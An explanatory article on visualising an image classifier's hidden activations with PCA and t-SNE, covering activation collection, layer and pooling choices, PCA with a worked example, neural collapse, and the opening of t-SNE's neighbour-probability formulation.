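# Mapping a classifier's hidden activations with PCA and t-SNE

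## What are hidden activations, and how are they collected?

An image classifier takes a picture and returns the name of a category, such as "pizza" or "tabby cat". Nearly all current classifiers are neural networks, long chains of simple arithmetic whose constants come from training on labelled examples. Between the pixels and the category name, the network computes many lists of numbers, called hidden activations. To inspect a network, researchers take the list that one stage computes for each of several hundred or several thousand pictures, reduce each list to two numbers, and plot each picture as a dot. The two most common methods for reducing the lists are principal component analysis (PCA), which dates from the early twentieth century, and t-distributed stochastic neighbour embedding (t-SNE), from 2008. Dots coloured by category often fall into groups, but it is hard to work out what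 those groups imply about the network.

### From pixels to a class name

A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels enters the network as 150,528 numbers, a red, a green and a blue value for each pixel. The network passes them through a series of layers. A layer consists of neurons, and each neuron is a small formula. In the simplest kind of network, described by Rauber, Fadel and colleagues, in *Visualizing the Hidden Activity of Artificial Neural Networks*, neuron $j$ takes the outputs $a_k$ of the previous layer and computes a weighted sum:

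$$z_j = b_j + \sum_k w_{jk}\, a_k$$

Training adjusts the weights $w_{jk}$ and the bias $b_j$. An activation function turns $z_j$ into the neuron's output, called its activation. A common choice is the rectified linear unit (ReLU), $\max(0, z_j)$, which keeps positive values and replaces negative ones with zero.

A layer's activation vector is the list of its neurons' outputs for one image. A layer of 512 neurons gives a vector of 512 numbers, which is also a point in 512-dimensional space. A hidden layer is any layer between the input and the output. Since a layer's output depends only on the trained constants and the previous layer's output, Rauber and colleagues treat each activation vector as an alternative representation of the image.

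Most image networks of the 2010s were convolutional. In a convolutional layer, each neuron covers only a small window of the picture, and the network reuses the same weights at every position. The output is a stack of grids, called channels, each showing how strongly one pattern of weights responded at each position. ResNet-18, a convolutional network with 11.7 million trained parameters, is still widely used. For one picture, its first block of layers outputs 64 channels of 56 by 56 positions, and its third block outputs 256 channels of 14 by 14. Near the end, the network averages each of the last block's 512 channels over all positions, which leaves 512 numbers.

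Those 512 numbers are the activation vector of the penultimate layer, the last hidden layer before the final linear classification step. That step computes one raw score, or logit, for each class: a weighted sum of the 512 numbers plus a bias. The softmax function converts the logits $z_1, \dots, z_C$ of the $C$ classes into probabilities that add up to one:

$$p_c = \frac{e^{z_c}}{\sum_k e^{z_k}}$$

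The class with the largest probability is the network's prediction.

### The activation table and what people use it for

Suppose a researcher runs $n$ images through the network and records a layer with $D$ neurons. The result is a table with $n$ rows and $D$ columns, one row per image. PCA or t-SNE turns it into a table with $n$ rows and 2 columns, and the two columns are the coordinates of the dots. The class labels play no part in this. They come in only at the end, as colours, so a patch of one colour on the map cannot be there because the method had access to the labels. (The network did have access to labels during training, which is a different matter.)

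The practice took its familiar form in 2013 with *DeCAF*, by Donahue, Jia and colleagues. They trained a copy of the convolutional network that had won the previous year's ImageNet competition, a contest in sorting photographs into 1,000 categories. They wanted to know whether its late hidden activations could serve as ready-made features for other tasks. For a first impression, they ran t-SNE on the activations and coloured the points by broad groups, such as indoor and outdoor scenes, which the network had not been trained to tell apart. The points grouped clearly by meaning in a late layer but not in an early one. The late layer also grouped images by meaning on SUN-397, a separate collection of scene photographs. Two older, hand-designed image descriptors failed to separate the groups. The paper appeared at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2014 and won the conference's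 Test of Time Award ten years later.

The network is now outdated. It misclassified 42.9% of the competition's validation images, while the most accurate model listed in *Models and pre-trained weights*, the catalogue of the widely used neural network library PyTorch, misclassifies about 11%. The procedure for drawing the map has changed much less. For some years, researchers mostly used such maps as quick illustrations to suggest that a model worked. In 2016, Rauber and colleagues criticized this practice and studied the maps themselves.

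*Low-dimensional embeddings of high-dimensional data* (de Bodt, Diaz-Papkovich and colleagues, 2025), a review of such maps across the sciences, describes three uses for them. The first is exploration, where a plot can suggest a new hypothesis, which then has to be tested by other means. The second is quality control, since wrong labels, duplicated samples and processing errors tend to stand out on a plot. The third is communication, since few readers will download a dataset, but most will look at a picture of it and may notice something the text left out. The review advises against resting any definitive claim on a two-dimensional map alone.

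### Collecting the activations

The procedure is short enough to write out. In rough pseudocode:

```
model = trained network, in evaluation mode
attach a recorder to the chosen layer

for each batch of images:
    x = preprocess(batch)            # exactly as in training
    logits = model(x)                # recorder copies the layer's output
    a = recorded output              # images x channels x height x width
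    v = average of a over height and width     # or flatten it
    add v to the activation table
    add true label, predicted label and file name to a second table

positions = reduce(activation table, to 2 columns)
plot positions, coloured by true label
```

Most of these lines involve a decision, and the first is which images to use. Held-out images are the sensible default, because a network can fit its training images very closely, in part by memorising them, and a map of those images may then look tidier than a map of new ones. Donahue and colleagues mapped the validation set, which the network had never trained on, "to avoid overfitting effects". Training images are the right choice when the question concerns the training data, such as which of its images are mislabelled. Rauber and colleagues drew 2,000 test images at random from each dataset and used the same 2,000 for every map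 of that dataset, so a difference between two of those maps cannot come from a different draw of images. They used only 2,000 to keep the plots readable.

Preprocessing causes more trouble. Each picture needs the same resizing, cropping and rescaling of pixel values that the network had in training. According to PyTorch's catalogue, there is no standard recipe, and the recipe can differ even between two sets of weights for the same architecture. Using the wrong one raises no error message, but it makes the activations, and so the map, somewhat wrong. Random flips and crops, which many people add to training images for variety, don't belong here. An easy check is to compute the accuracy from the stored predictions and compare it with the published figure for the model. If it is several points lower on the same test set, an earlier step is wrong and the map is not worth reading yet.

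Evaluation mode matters because some layers, commonly dropout and batch normalisation, behave differently during training. In the version of dropout that Donahue and colleagues describe, a random half of a layer's activations are set to zero at each training step, while at test time all of them are kept and multiplied by 0.5. With dropout still active, the same picture would produce different activations on every run. During training, batch normalisation rescales each activation by the mean and variance of the current batch of images, so a picture's activation vector depends on the other pictures in its batch. In evaluation mode, the layer instead uses fixed estimates of the mean and variance, which PyTorch updates as a running average during training. Forgetting to switch modes also lets the new images alter those estimates, which changes the model under study.

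The command `model.eval()` switches the network to evaluation mode. People often confuse it with the command that turns off gradients, the derivatives that training needs, but PyTorch's *Autograd mechanics* stresses that the two are unrelated. Recording activations calls for both. Turning off gradients saves time and memory without changing the activations, so forgetting to do it doesn't affect the map. Omitting `model.eval()` spoils the map because the network stays in training mode, which changes the activations.

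The recorder can be a forward hook, a function that the software calls with a layer's output each time that layer finishes computing. Hooks are still standard. *PE-Mamba* (2026), for example, a detector of AI-generated images, uses them to collect a vector of 1,536 numbers after every block of a large vision model. The alternative is to build a copy of the network that ends at the chosen layer. For the penultimate layer of ResNet-18, this takes one line of code, which Birchfield (2026) gives in *Introduction to Computer Vision*. The line replaces the final classification step with a function that returns its input unchanged, so the network outputs that layer's 512 numbers instead of 1,000 logits. Because the logits are missing, getting the predictions requires a separate run.

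Readers need the predicted labels in the second table to see where the mistakes fall. Rauber and colleagues drew each misclassified image as a triangle in the colour of the class the network wrongly predicted, so that one plot showed both the true grouping and the errors. File names let the reader trace an odd dot back to its photograph, which is usually the quickest way to find out why it is odd.

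### Which layer?

The penultimate layer is the usual choice for a question about the classifier's decisions, because the final step uses only that layer's activations, but other layers are also worth mapping. The map in *DeCAF*, for example, shows DeCAF6, the hidden layer just before the penultimate one, DeCAF7. The paper's results give some support for this choice. Simple classifiers trained on each layer's activations to recognise objects in Caltech-101, another image collection, scored at best 86.9% with DeCAF6 and about 85.7% with DeCAF7. DeCAF5, the output of the last convolutional stage, did much worse, at 77% or below.

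Research on current models has widened the choice of layers to map. Many of these models are vision transformers, which cut the picture into square patches and keep one vector, or token, for each patch through all their layers. *Perception Encoder* (2025), which introduced a family of vision models from Meta, states in its subtitle that the best visual embeddings (activation vectors for general use) "are not at the output of the network". *Vertical Fusion* (2026) adds that the layers of a vision transformer resemble one another more than those of a convolutional network do, with considerable redundancy, and argues that any method that picks a single "optimal" layer limits itself. If a map of one transformer layer shows nothing, that result applies only to that layer. Mapping several depths takes little extra work, since one pass through the network can record them all. Because layers differ,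 a map is nearly uninterpretable unless its layer is stated.

Naming a layer doesn't always specify which activations are meant, because many layers end in a ReLU and the activations before and after it are different vectors. If a neuron's weighted sum is −3 for one image and −0.1 for another, the images differ by 2.9 on that neuron before the ReLU, but both have a value of zero after it. The next layer receives only the values after the ReLU, so they are the better choice for studying what the network uses later. Software shortcuts can make this choice without the user noticing. In PyTorch's *Feature extraction for model inspection*, the name "layer4" for the network ResNet-50 means the last operation in that block, which is a ReLU, and the guide warns that the last operation in a block is not always the output the user wanted.

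### From a grid to a vector

A convolutional layer outputs a stack of grids for each image, but PCA and t-SNE need a single list of numbers. One way to get that list is to flatten the stack by writing all its numbers in a row. In the example from PyTorch's *create_feature_extractor*, the first block of ResNet-18 outputs 64 × 56 × 56 = 200,704 numbers per image. At 4 bytes each, that is about 0.8 megabytes per image, or about 8 gigabytes for 10,000 images. MathWorks' *View Network Behavior Using tsne*, a MATLAB example, flattens an early layer of another small network and also gets 200,704 numbers per image, for a validation set of only about 340 food photographs. The widest layers of a larger network, ResNet-152, output up to 800,000 numbers per image, according to Fleuret's *Looking at activations*.

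The other way is to average each channel over its positions. This reduces the output of the same ResNet-18 layer to 64 numbers per image and shrinks the table for 10,000 images from 8 gigabytes to about 2.6 megabytes.

What the two tables record matters more than how much storage they need. In a flattened table, each column represents one pattern at one place, so two photographs of the same dog, one with the dog at the left edge and one with it at the right, can have very different rows. Averaging keeps how much of each pattern a picture contains but discards where it was, so the two photographs end up close together. Two pictures with the same parts in a different arrangement might too. Averaging is easy to defend for the last block of a ResNet, since the network does the same before it classifies. For an early layer, the researcher adds the averaging, which discards positions that the network's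 later layers can use. Rauber and colleagues avoided the problem by recording only the fully connected layers of their convolutional networks, which have no positions.

Shortening the flattened vectors before running t-SNE reduces their size while keeping some of the position information. Donahue and colleagues shortened an older image descriptor from 16,000 dimensions to 512 by projecting it onto random directions. Random projections take little compute and roughly preserve the distances between points, which t-SNE uses to build its map. Many people now use PCA for this first reduction.

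Vision transformers raise the same question in another form. The standard model ViT-Base, as *Leveraging Intermediate Features of Vision Transformer for Face Anti-Spoofing* (2025) describes it, takes a picture of 224 by 224 pixels, cuts it into patches of 16 by 16, and processes them in 12 layers. That makes 196 patch tokens. The original design adds one more, the class token, which belongs to no patch and gathers information from all of them, and it classifies from the final layer's class token alone. A researcher can therefore record the class token or average the $N$ patch tokens $x_i$, which *Foveated Probes Recover Localized Binding Information in Vision Foundation Models* (2026) writes as

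$$z_{\text{gap}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} x_i$$

In a model that classifies from the class token, the final layer's patch tokens don't affect the prediction. A map of their average may still be interesting, but it shows activations the classifier doesn't use. Models without a class token don't offer a choice between that token and the patch average. The largest *Perception Encoder* model is one example, although the smaller ones do have a class token.

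*Sparse Prototype Code Underlies Classification and Prediction Across Modalities* (2026), which compares many trained networks, uses the final layer's class token for vision transformers and the last stage's output, averaged over positions, for convolutional networks. The common defaults as of 2026 look much the same.

### Centring and scaling

Centring the completed table is the last step before drawing that can change the map. It subtracts each column's mean over all images from every value in that column. PCA routinely includes this step. It makes no difference to t-SNE with straight-line distances, because moving every point by the same amount doesn't change the distances between them.

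Scaling does affect the distances between images. If one neuron's activation varies between 0 and 100 across the images and another's between 0 and 1, the first will dominate the distances. de Bodt and colleagues compare this problem to a change of units, since a column in millimetres weighs a thousand times more than the same column in metres, though the objects are unchanged. Dividing each centred column by its standard deviation, known as z-scoring, gives all neurons equal weight, and *Sparse Prototype Code Underlies Classification and Prediction Across Modalities* does this before any analysis. But a neuron that hardly ever responds, and whose small variations may be noise, then counts as much as the most active one.

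Scaling to unit length works on rows instead. It divides each image's activation vector by its own length, so that only its direction remains. The vectors (1, 2) and (10, 20) lie about 20 units apart before this step and coincide after it. For two unit vectors $u$ and $v$ at an angle $\theta$, the squared distance is

$$\lVert u - v \rVert^2 = 2 - 2\cos\theta$$

so a map of unit vectors is a map of angles. This is reasonable if the direction carries the content of the picture and the length carries mostly its strength or contrast. But the length also matters to the classifier. Doubling a penultimate activation vector doubles the gaps between the logits, apart from the biases, and so usually makes the network more confident. A map of unit vectors cannot show that. The order of operations counts as well. After a ReLU no entry is negative, so no two vectors stand more than 90 degrees apart;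 subtracting the column means first removes that limit and changes the angles.

None of these settings is correct for every purpose. de Bodt and colleagues say only that the best preprocessing depends on the field and on knowing how the data arose, which is fair but gives little practical guidance. A workable rule is to start with the unscaled values that the next layer receives, then redraw the map with one or two other settings. A group that appears under only one setting may be an artifact of that setting.

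### Why not map the final probabilities?

The softmax probabilities are the easiest numbers to collect, and their maps separate the classes most clearly. In the MathWorks example, which uses nine kinds of food, an early layer shows no grouping by class, the final convolutional layer shows some, and the softmax layer shows the most. This doesn't necessarily make the softmax map the best picture of what the network has learned.

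A map of the softmax probabilities mostly shows which class the network predicted. The nine probabilities add up to one, so only eight can vary independently, and training pushes them towards a pattern with one entry near 1 and the rest near 0. Any two photographs that the network classifies as pizza with high confidence get almost the same nine numbers, however else they differ. An example with three classes shows how information is lost. If one image has logits 10, 2 and 1 and another has 14, 1 and 6, the logit vectors lie about 6.5 apart, and the second image has more in common with the third class. After the softmax, both images give the first class a probability above 0.999, and the distance between them is about 0.0004.

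Donahue and colleagues had a related reason for leaving such layers out of their plots. The network is trained to separate the classes, so they can be expected to be separable close to the output, and a map of the 1,000 classes there was judged "not very interesting". MathWorks does use the softmax map to find errors, such as a hamburger that sits among the French fries because there are fries at the edge of the photograph. A table of predictions sorted by confidence would turn up many of the same pictures. Showing how the network arranges images before it classifies them requires a map of a hidden layer.

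## What does PCA show about a layer?

PCA makes a map by projecting the points of an activation table onto a plane, as a lamp casts the shadow of a wire sculpture onto a wall. It uses the plane on which the projected points spread out most. The calculation is ordinary linear algebra and can be done by hand for a small enough table.

### How PCA chooses its axes

Let $x_i$ be the activation vector of image $i$, in a table of $n$ images and $D$ neurons. After centring, which moves the average vector $\bar{x}$ to zero, PCA computes the covariance matrix:

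$$C = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(x_i-\bar{x})(x_i-\bar{x})^{\top}$$

This matrix is $D \times D$, and its diagonal holds each neuron's variance. The entry for two different neurons is positive if both tend to be high on the same images, and negative if one tends to be high where the other is low.

A direction in activation space is a vector $v$ of length 1, and the variance of the images along it is $v^{\top}Cv$. The first principal component is the direction for which this number is largest. By calculus, such a direction has to satisfy

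$$Cv = \lambda v$$

which makes $v$ an eigenvector of $C$ and $\lambda$ its eigenvalue. Multiplying both sides by $v^{\top}$ gives $v^{\top}Cv = \lambda$, so the eigenvalue is the variance along the component. Shlens (2014), in *A Tutorial on Principal Component Analysis*, builds up the other components one at a time: each is the direction with the most variance among those at right angles to all the earlier ones. The coordinate of image $i$ on component $j$, and that component's explained variance, are

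$$t_{ij} = v_j^{\top}(x_i-\bar{x}), \qquad \text{share}_j = \frac{\lambda_j}{\sum_k \lambda_k}$$

The map plots $t_{i1}$ against $t_{i2}$. Some texts, including *Learning with Covariance Matrices* (Sihag, Cavallo and colleagues, 2026), divide by $n-1$ instead of $n$ in the covariance matrix. This makes every eigenvalue slightly larger but doesn't change each component's share of the variance.

Shlens uses a ball on a spring to explain why a few components may be enough to describe the data. Three cameras film the ball, and each records two coordinates, giving six numbers at every moment. But the ball only moves back and forth along one line, so without noise a single component would capture all the variance in the six columns. Neurons that respond to the same thing are redundant in the same way, so the activations of a layer of 512 neurons may vary mainly along far fewer than 512 directions.

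PCA can be hard to compute for early layers because of their size. A layer of 512 neurons has a small covariance matrix, but a flattened layer with 200,704 columns would need one with about 40 billion entries. Sihag and colleagues note that the computation needed to find eigenvectors grows with the cube of the number of columns. Software can avoid this by working from the images instead of the columns, since $n$ centred images vary in at most $n-1$ directions.

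### A worked example

Suppose a layer has three neurons and the table covers four images, two of class A and two of class B. In each class, one image produces a weak response and the other a strong one. The average activation vector is (2.5, 2.5, 1).

| Image | Activations | After centring | Component 1 | Component 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, weak | (4, 0, 1) | (1.5, −2.5, 0) | 2.83 | −0.71 |
| A, strong | (6, 0, 1) | (3.5, −2.5, 0) | 4.24 | 0.71 |
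| B, weak | (0, 4, 1) | (−2.5, 1.5, 0) | −2.83 | −0.71 |
| B, strong | (0, 6, 1) | (−2.5, 3.5, 0) | −4.24 | 0.71 |

The variance of the first neuron is $(1.5^2 + 3.5^2 + 2.5^2 + 2.5^2)/4 = 6.75$, and the second neuron has the same variance. Their covariance is $-25/4 = -6.25$. The third neuron never changes, so all its entries are zero:

$$C = \begin{pmatrix} 6.75 & -6.25 & 0 \\ -6.25 & 6.75 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

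The eigenvectors are $(1,-1,0)/\sqrt{2}$, $(1,1,0)/\sqrt{2}$ and $(0,0,1)$, with eigenvalues 13, 0.5 and 0. (As a check on the first, the top row gives $6.75 + 6.25 = 13$.) The total variance is 13.5, so the first component accounts for 13/13.5 = 96.3% of it and the second for 3.7%.

The first component is the activation of neuron 1 minus that of neuron 2, up to a constant. Class A lies on the positive side and class B on the negative side. The second component adds the two activations and shows the strength of the response, with both weak images at −0.71 and both strong ones at 0.71. Strength also affects the first component, where the strong image of each class lies further from zero. The third neuron doesn't appear on the map. It may still feed into the logits, but it adds the same amount for every image.

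### What the axes offer, and what they leave out

In this example, anyone can read the meaning of the axes off the eigenvectors. This takes more work with real layers, where a component is a weighted sum of hundreds of neurons, but we can still inspect the weights, and distances along an axis keep their units. This is probably why PCA maps have lasted so long. The earliest one de Bodt and colleagues found dates from 1960 and shows shell measurements of 48 turtles.

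PCA also gives the same result each time. Hoyt and Owen (2021), in *Probing neural networks with t-SNE, class-specific projections and a guided tour*, count this among its advantages over t-SNE, whose maps depend on random numbers. Only the sign of each component is arbitrary, since $-v$ captures as much variance as $v$, so two programs may draw mirror images of the same map.

PCA can also place new images on an existing map. A researcher can compute $\bar{x}$ and the components from the training images, store them, and project test images onto the same axes. In the worked example, a new image with activations (5, 0, 1) lands at (3.54, 0), halfway between the two images of class A, and the old points stay where they were.

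But an image with activations (5, 0, 9) lands on the same spot. It lies 8 units away from every other image along the third neuron, a direction the map omits because it had no variance in the original table. The main limit of a PCA map is that points that overlap in two components may be far apart in a third. Projecting onto perpendicular axes never lengthens a distance, so two images that are 5 units apart on the map are at least 5 units apart in the layer, provided that the plot uses the same scale for both axes.

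The explained variance shows roughly how much the map leaves out. If two components carry 95% of the variance, little of the spread lies outside the plane. If they carry 15%, most of it does, and two classes that overlap on the map may well be separate in the layer itself. Explained variance doesn't show whether the missing directions matter to the classifier. Shlens lists as one of PCA's assumptions that large variances are important, but a classifier can depend on a direction in which the images hardly vary.

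### Neural collapse

For a well-trained classifier, a low figure may reflect a very orderly layer. In *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020) trained three types of convolutional network on seven standard image datasets. They followed the common practice of training long after the networks had stopped making mistakes on the training images, and recorded the penultimate layer's activations during training.

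Papyan and colleagues found that the activations for images of each class shrank towards their class average. After centring, the class averages approached equal lengths and equal angles to one another, with a cosine of $-1/(K-1)$ between any two of the $K$ classes. This is as far apart as $K$ equally spaced directions can be. The averages of two classes end up at opposite ends of a line, those of three at the corners of an equilateral triangle, and those of four at the corners of a regular tetrahedron. The general shape is called a simplex, and it needs $K-1$ dimensions. The weights of the final classification step also lined up with the class averages, so the network in effect chose the class with the nearest average. They called this process neural collapse.

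The effect on PCA follows from the geometry. Assume equally many images per class and complete collapse, so that every image sits exactly on its class average. Write $m_c$ for the centred average of class $c$, with length $r$, and put these vectors side by side as the columns of a matrix $M$. The covariance matrix is then

$$C = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{c=1}^{K} m_c m_c^{\top} = \frac{1}{K}MM^{\top}$$

The matrices $MM^{\top}$ and $M^{\top}M$ have the same non-zero eigenvalues, and $M^{\top}M$ is easy to write down because it contains only the products of pairs of class averages. These are $r^2$ on the diagonal and $-r^2/(K-1)$ everywhere else, which is the same as

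$$M^{\top}M = \frac{r^2K}{K-1}\left(I - \frac{1}{K}\mathbf{1}\mathbf{1}^{\top}\right)$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix and $\mathbf{1}$ is a column of ones. The matrix in brackets subtracts the average from a list of $K$ numbers. It turns a list of equal numbers into zeros and leaves any list that already averages zero unchanged, so it has one eigenvalue of 0 and $K-1$ eigenvalues of 1. Dividing by $K$ gives the eigenvalues of $C$: there are $K-1$ of them, all equal to $r^2/(K-1)$. Each component therefore carries $1/(K-1)$ of the variance, and a map of two components carries $2/(K-1)$.

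| Number of classes | Variance on a two-component map |
|---|---|
| 3 | 100% |
| 4 | 67% |
| 10 | 22% |
| 100 | 2.0% |
| 1,000 | 0.2% |

A second problem is that PCA has no unique best plane when the eigenvalues are equal. With ten fully collapsed classes, for example, one possible plane contains the line from class 1 to class 2 and the line from the centre to their midpoint. On this plane, classes 1 and 2 stand apart while the other eight fall on a single point. Another plane shows the ten classes as the corners of a regular ten-sided polygon. Both planes carry exactly 2/9 of the variance, so they are equally good by PCA's criterion. A reader might conclude from the first map that the network confuses eight classes, or from the second that the classes form a ring with neighbours and opposites. Both conclusions would be wrong, because every class in the layer is equally far from every other.

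Real eigenvalues are never exactly equal, and small irregularities decide which plane comes out. Sihag and colleagues state how unreliable this is. The chance that an estimated component leans noticeably towards the wrong true component has an upper bound proportional to

$$\frac{1}{n(\lambda_i-\lambda_j)^2}$$

where $\lambda_i$ and $\lambda_j$ are the two eigenvalues. If the gap between them halves, the same guarantee requires four times as many images. So PCA's repeatability has a limit. The same table always gives the same map, but a second sample of images from the same network may give a rather different one.

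Low explained variance has other causes too. If the activations spread equally in 512 directions, a two-component map would capture only 0.4% of the variance. A plot of all the eigenvalues in descending order distinguishes this case from collapse, which produces $K-1$ similar values followed by a steep drop that is absent when the spread is equal.

### How often does collapse occur?

Papyan and colleagues worked with balanced classes, training images and convolutional networks. More recent research has tested how far the result extends.

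Collapse depends heavily on the optimiser, the procedure that adjusts the weights during training. In *Optimizer choice matters for the emergence of Neural Collapse*, Zhao, Cheng and colleagues (2026) trained small convolutional networks about 3,900 times on three datasets with ten classes each. They varied the optimiser and the weight decay, which keeps pulling all weights towards zero. Collapse required weight decay in practice. It appeared with SGD and Adam but not with AdamW, which differs from Adam only in applying the decay directly to the weights instead of adding it to the gradient. In one comparison on pictures of clothing, a measure of the spread within classes relative to the spread between them ended at 0.05 with SGD, 0.04 with Adam and 0.20 with AdamW. Mixing the two forms of weight decay changed the degree of collapse but hardly affected accuracy on new images.

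This matters for current models because AdamW is the usual optimiser for vision transformers. The $2/(K-1)$ result is still relevant to them, because its derivation needs tight classes and equally spaced class averages but doesn't use the final step's weights. Zhao and colleagues found that AdamW could produce "partial" collapse. In its best run, the spread within classes and the deviation from equal spacing were as low as with any other optimiser, but the final weights failed to line up. A PCA map of such a network would have nearly the same problem as a map of a fully collapsed one.

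Theory also gives reason to expect collapse in modern designs. In *Neural Collapse is Globally Optimal in Deep Regularized ResNets and Transformers*, Súkeník, Lampert and Mondelli (2025) proved that the best possible solutions for certain deep ResNets and transformers are approximately collapsed, and get closer to full collapse as depth grows. For designs with two linear layers per block, the proof requires weight decay that weakens with depth. Training may not reach the best solution, so they also trained networks of 2 to 34 blocks, including vision transformers, and found that collapse increased with depth. However, these models were small and trained for 5,000 epochs (passes through the training data), compared with 300 or 350 in the original experiments.

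Collapse on training images may not extend to held-out images. *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning* (2022) reported that it did not carry over to test images for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 small colour photographs in ten classes. Yang, Steinhardt and Hu (2023), in *Are Neurons Actually Collapsed?*, note that another team had found the opposite, and their own experiments show that finer structure can survive inside a class that seems to have collapsed. For a map of test images, $2/(K-1)$ is best treated as a reference value, because the spread within classes adds variance that may lie inside or outside the plane.

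### Fewer classes, or one axis per class

Hoyt and Owen wanted to see how a 15-layer convolutional network arranged the four vehicle classes in CIFAR-10 (planes, cars, ships and trucks), which it sometimes mixed up. It labelled 26 of 1,000 test images of trucks as cars, and 36 of 1,000 test images of planes as ships. On a PCA map computed from all ten classes, the four vehicle classes overlapped heavily.

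One remedy was to run PCA again on the vehicle images alone. In the later layers, the four classes then appeared as long, narrow clouds spreading out from a common origin. The simplex calculation suggests why this helps. Four collapsed classes span only three dimensions, so two components capture 67% of their variance instead of 22%, and they would capture all the variance of any three collapsed classes. In layers 30 to 42 (of 60, in the software's numbering), the planes lay almost at the origin, and they separated clearly from the other vehicles only in later layers.

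The disadvantage is that every subset of classes needs its own PCA, and the axes of one map have no connection with those of the next. Hoyt and Owen therefore also computed one direction for each class. They took the images of class $k$ alone, centred them, and used their first principal component $\theta_k$ as the axis for that class:

$$\theta_k = \arg\max_{\lVert\theta\rVert=1}\ \theta^{\top}\tilde{X}_k^{\top}\tilde{X}_k\,\theta$$

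Here $\tilde{X}_k$ is the centred table for class $k$. The sign is chosen so that the class average lies further in the positive direction than the average of all images. Ten classes give ten axes, and any two make a map. Unlike in an ordinary PCA map, the two axes need not be perpendicular, so the plot can distort distances and angles.

On the map with a car axis and a truck axis, the two axes were almost parallel in the earliest layers, so cars and trucks varied in much the same way. By layer 18 the axes were nearly perpendicular, although the two clouds still overlapped. By layer 30 the classes had begun to separate, but trucks still tended to have positive values on the car axis. By layer 46 those values had turned negative, and the angle between the two clouds appeared to exceed 90 degrees. Planes and ships stayed close to zero on both axes throughout. Hoyt and Owen suggest that the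 network represents classes that are hard to tell apart almost as opposites. A simple classifier trained on each layer's activations gained little test accuracy after layer 30, so much of this rearrangement happened when the classes were already about as separable as they would become.

Some of the structure in such a map follows from how the axes are chosen. The car axis is the direction in which cars vary most, so a long streak of cars along it is expected. The positions of the other classes are the informative part. Unlike in ordinary PCA, the labels help determine the axes, so it is worth projecting test images onto axes computed from training images.

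Hoyt and Owen compared training and test images in animations that rotate smoothly from one pair of axes to another. In the later layers of the CIFAR-10 network, the classes looked like comets pointing away from a shared core. The tails of the test images reached further towards the core and overlapped, while those of the training images stayed apart. These shapes only partly match neural collapse, which predicts compact round clusters. The angles between classes match better. Neural collapse predicts an angle of about 96 degrees for ten classes, and most pairs of classes in the late layers were close to perpendicular.

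### Separating viewpoint, style and colour

Factors other than class also spread images out. Photographs of chairs differ in the design of the chair, the camera angle, the colour and the lighting, and a principal component may mix all of these. In *Understanding deep features with computer-generated imagery*, Aubry and Russell (2015) separated these factors by using images in which they controlled each one. They rendered 3D models of objects, including 1,261 chairs and 485 cars, and fed the images to three convolutional networks of the early 2010s: AlexNet, the ImageNet winner that *DeCAF* had copied; Places, which had the same design but was trained to recognise scenes; and a network from the VGG group at Oxford.

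When they varied both the model and its rotation and ran PCA on the activations directly, the map was hard to interpret, because it mixed viewpoint with what they called style, the differences between one chair or car and another. So they averaged before running PCA. To study viewpoint, they took all the pictures from one angle, averaged their activation vectors over every model, and repeated this for each angle. Style largely cancels out in such an average. Averaging each model over all angles isolates style in the same way. For a picture of model $s$ from angle $v$, this splits the centred activation vector into

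$$F(s,v) = F_{\text{style}}(s) + F_{\text{view}}(v) + \Delta(s,v)$$

where the residual $\Delta$ is whatever the two averages can't account for when added together. If every model appears at every angle, the three parts are uncorrelated and their variances add up to the total. PCA on the viewpoint averages alone then gives a map of viewpoint, and PCA on the style averages gives a map of style.

The viewpoint maps were interpretable. In the last convolutional stage of AlexNet, a car facing left was close to a car facing right, which looks much like its mirror image, while chairs facing left and right were far apart. In the next layer's map, left-facing and right-facing views were largely no longer separated.

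The shares of variance show the same trend. The figures below are for AlexNet, averaged over five kinds of object. Viewpoint includes rotation, position in the picture and size.

| Part of the activations | Last convolutional stage | Next hidden layer | Penultimate layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Viewpoint | 26.4% | 19.4% | 15.6% |
| Style | 28.2% | 40.3% | 49.4% |
| Residual | 45.0% | 40.3% | 35.0% |

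In the penultimate layer, about 6 components captured 95% of the viewpoint variance, but capturing the same share of the style variance took about 97 components. A map with two axes can therefore show viewpoint fairly well, but it must leave out most of the variation in style.

The effect of colour depended more on what the network had been trained to do. In a test that varied background colour and style, background colour accounted for 35.1% of the variance in the penultimate layer of Places but only 14.4% in AlexNet. Aubry and Russell suggest that colour is more informative about the type of scene than about the type of object. They also tested 1,331 single-colour pictures. In both networks, the first two components arranged these pictures roughly in a colour wheel, though neither network had been trained on such pictures. Two components still missed some of the variation. It took about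 20 to capture 95% of the variance, even though three numbers fully describe each colour.

This averaging requires images of every object at every angle, which ordinary photographs rarely provide. But PCA's axes are fixed, so other images can be projected onto them. Aubry and Russell projected ImageNet photographs of chairs and cars onto the axes found with rendered models, and the photographs fell into similar arrangements by viewpoint and style. They also repeated the full analysis on ETH-80, which has photographs of 80 real objects from 41 angles each. The trend was the same but weaker. Between AlexNet's last convolutional stage and its penultimate layer, rotation's share fell from 35.4% to 29.5% and style's rose from 21.6% to 30.5%.

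## How does t-SNE decide where to put each image?

Unlike PCA, which projects every activation vector onto the same plane, t-SNE has no single formula that gives each image's position. It starts with a dot for each image at a provisional position, measures how badly the dots reproduce the neighbourhoods in the activation table, and shifts all the dots slightly to reduce the mismatch. It repeats the measuring and shifting several hundred times or more. *Visualizing Data using t-SNE* (van der Maaten and Hinton, 2008) introduced the method as an improvement on stochastic neighbour embedding (SNE), which Hinton and Roweis had published in 2002. The paper's criticism of PCA was that it concentrates on keeping dissimilar points far apart, when for data that lie on a curved surface it is usually more important to keep very similar points close together.

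### From distances to neighbour probabilities

The first step turns the straight-line distances between activation vectors into probabilities. Imagine drawing one neighbour for image $i$ at random, where nearby images are more likely to come up than distant ones. The probability of drawing image $j$ is

$$p_{j|i} = \frac{\exp\left(-\lVert x_i - x_j\rVert^2 / 2\sigma_i^2\right)}{\sum_{k \neq i}\exp\left(-\lVert x_i - x_k\rVert^2 / 2\sigma_i^2\right)}$$

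The numerator is a Gaussian, or bell curve, centred on image $i$, and $\sigma_i$ is its width. The denominator makes the probabilities for image $i$ add up to one. An image can't be its own neighbour, so $p_{i|i}$ is zero. The curve falls off so quickly that an image five widths away gets a weight of about 0.000004, so distant images have practically no influence at this stage.

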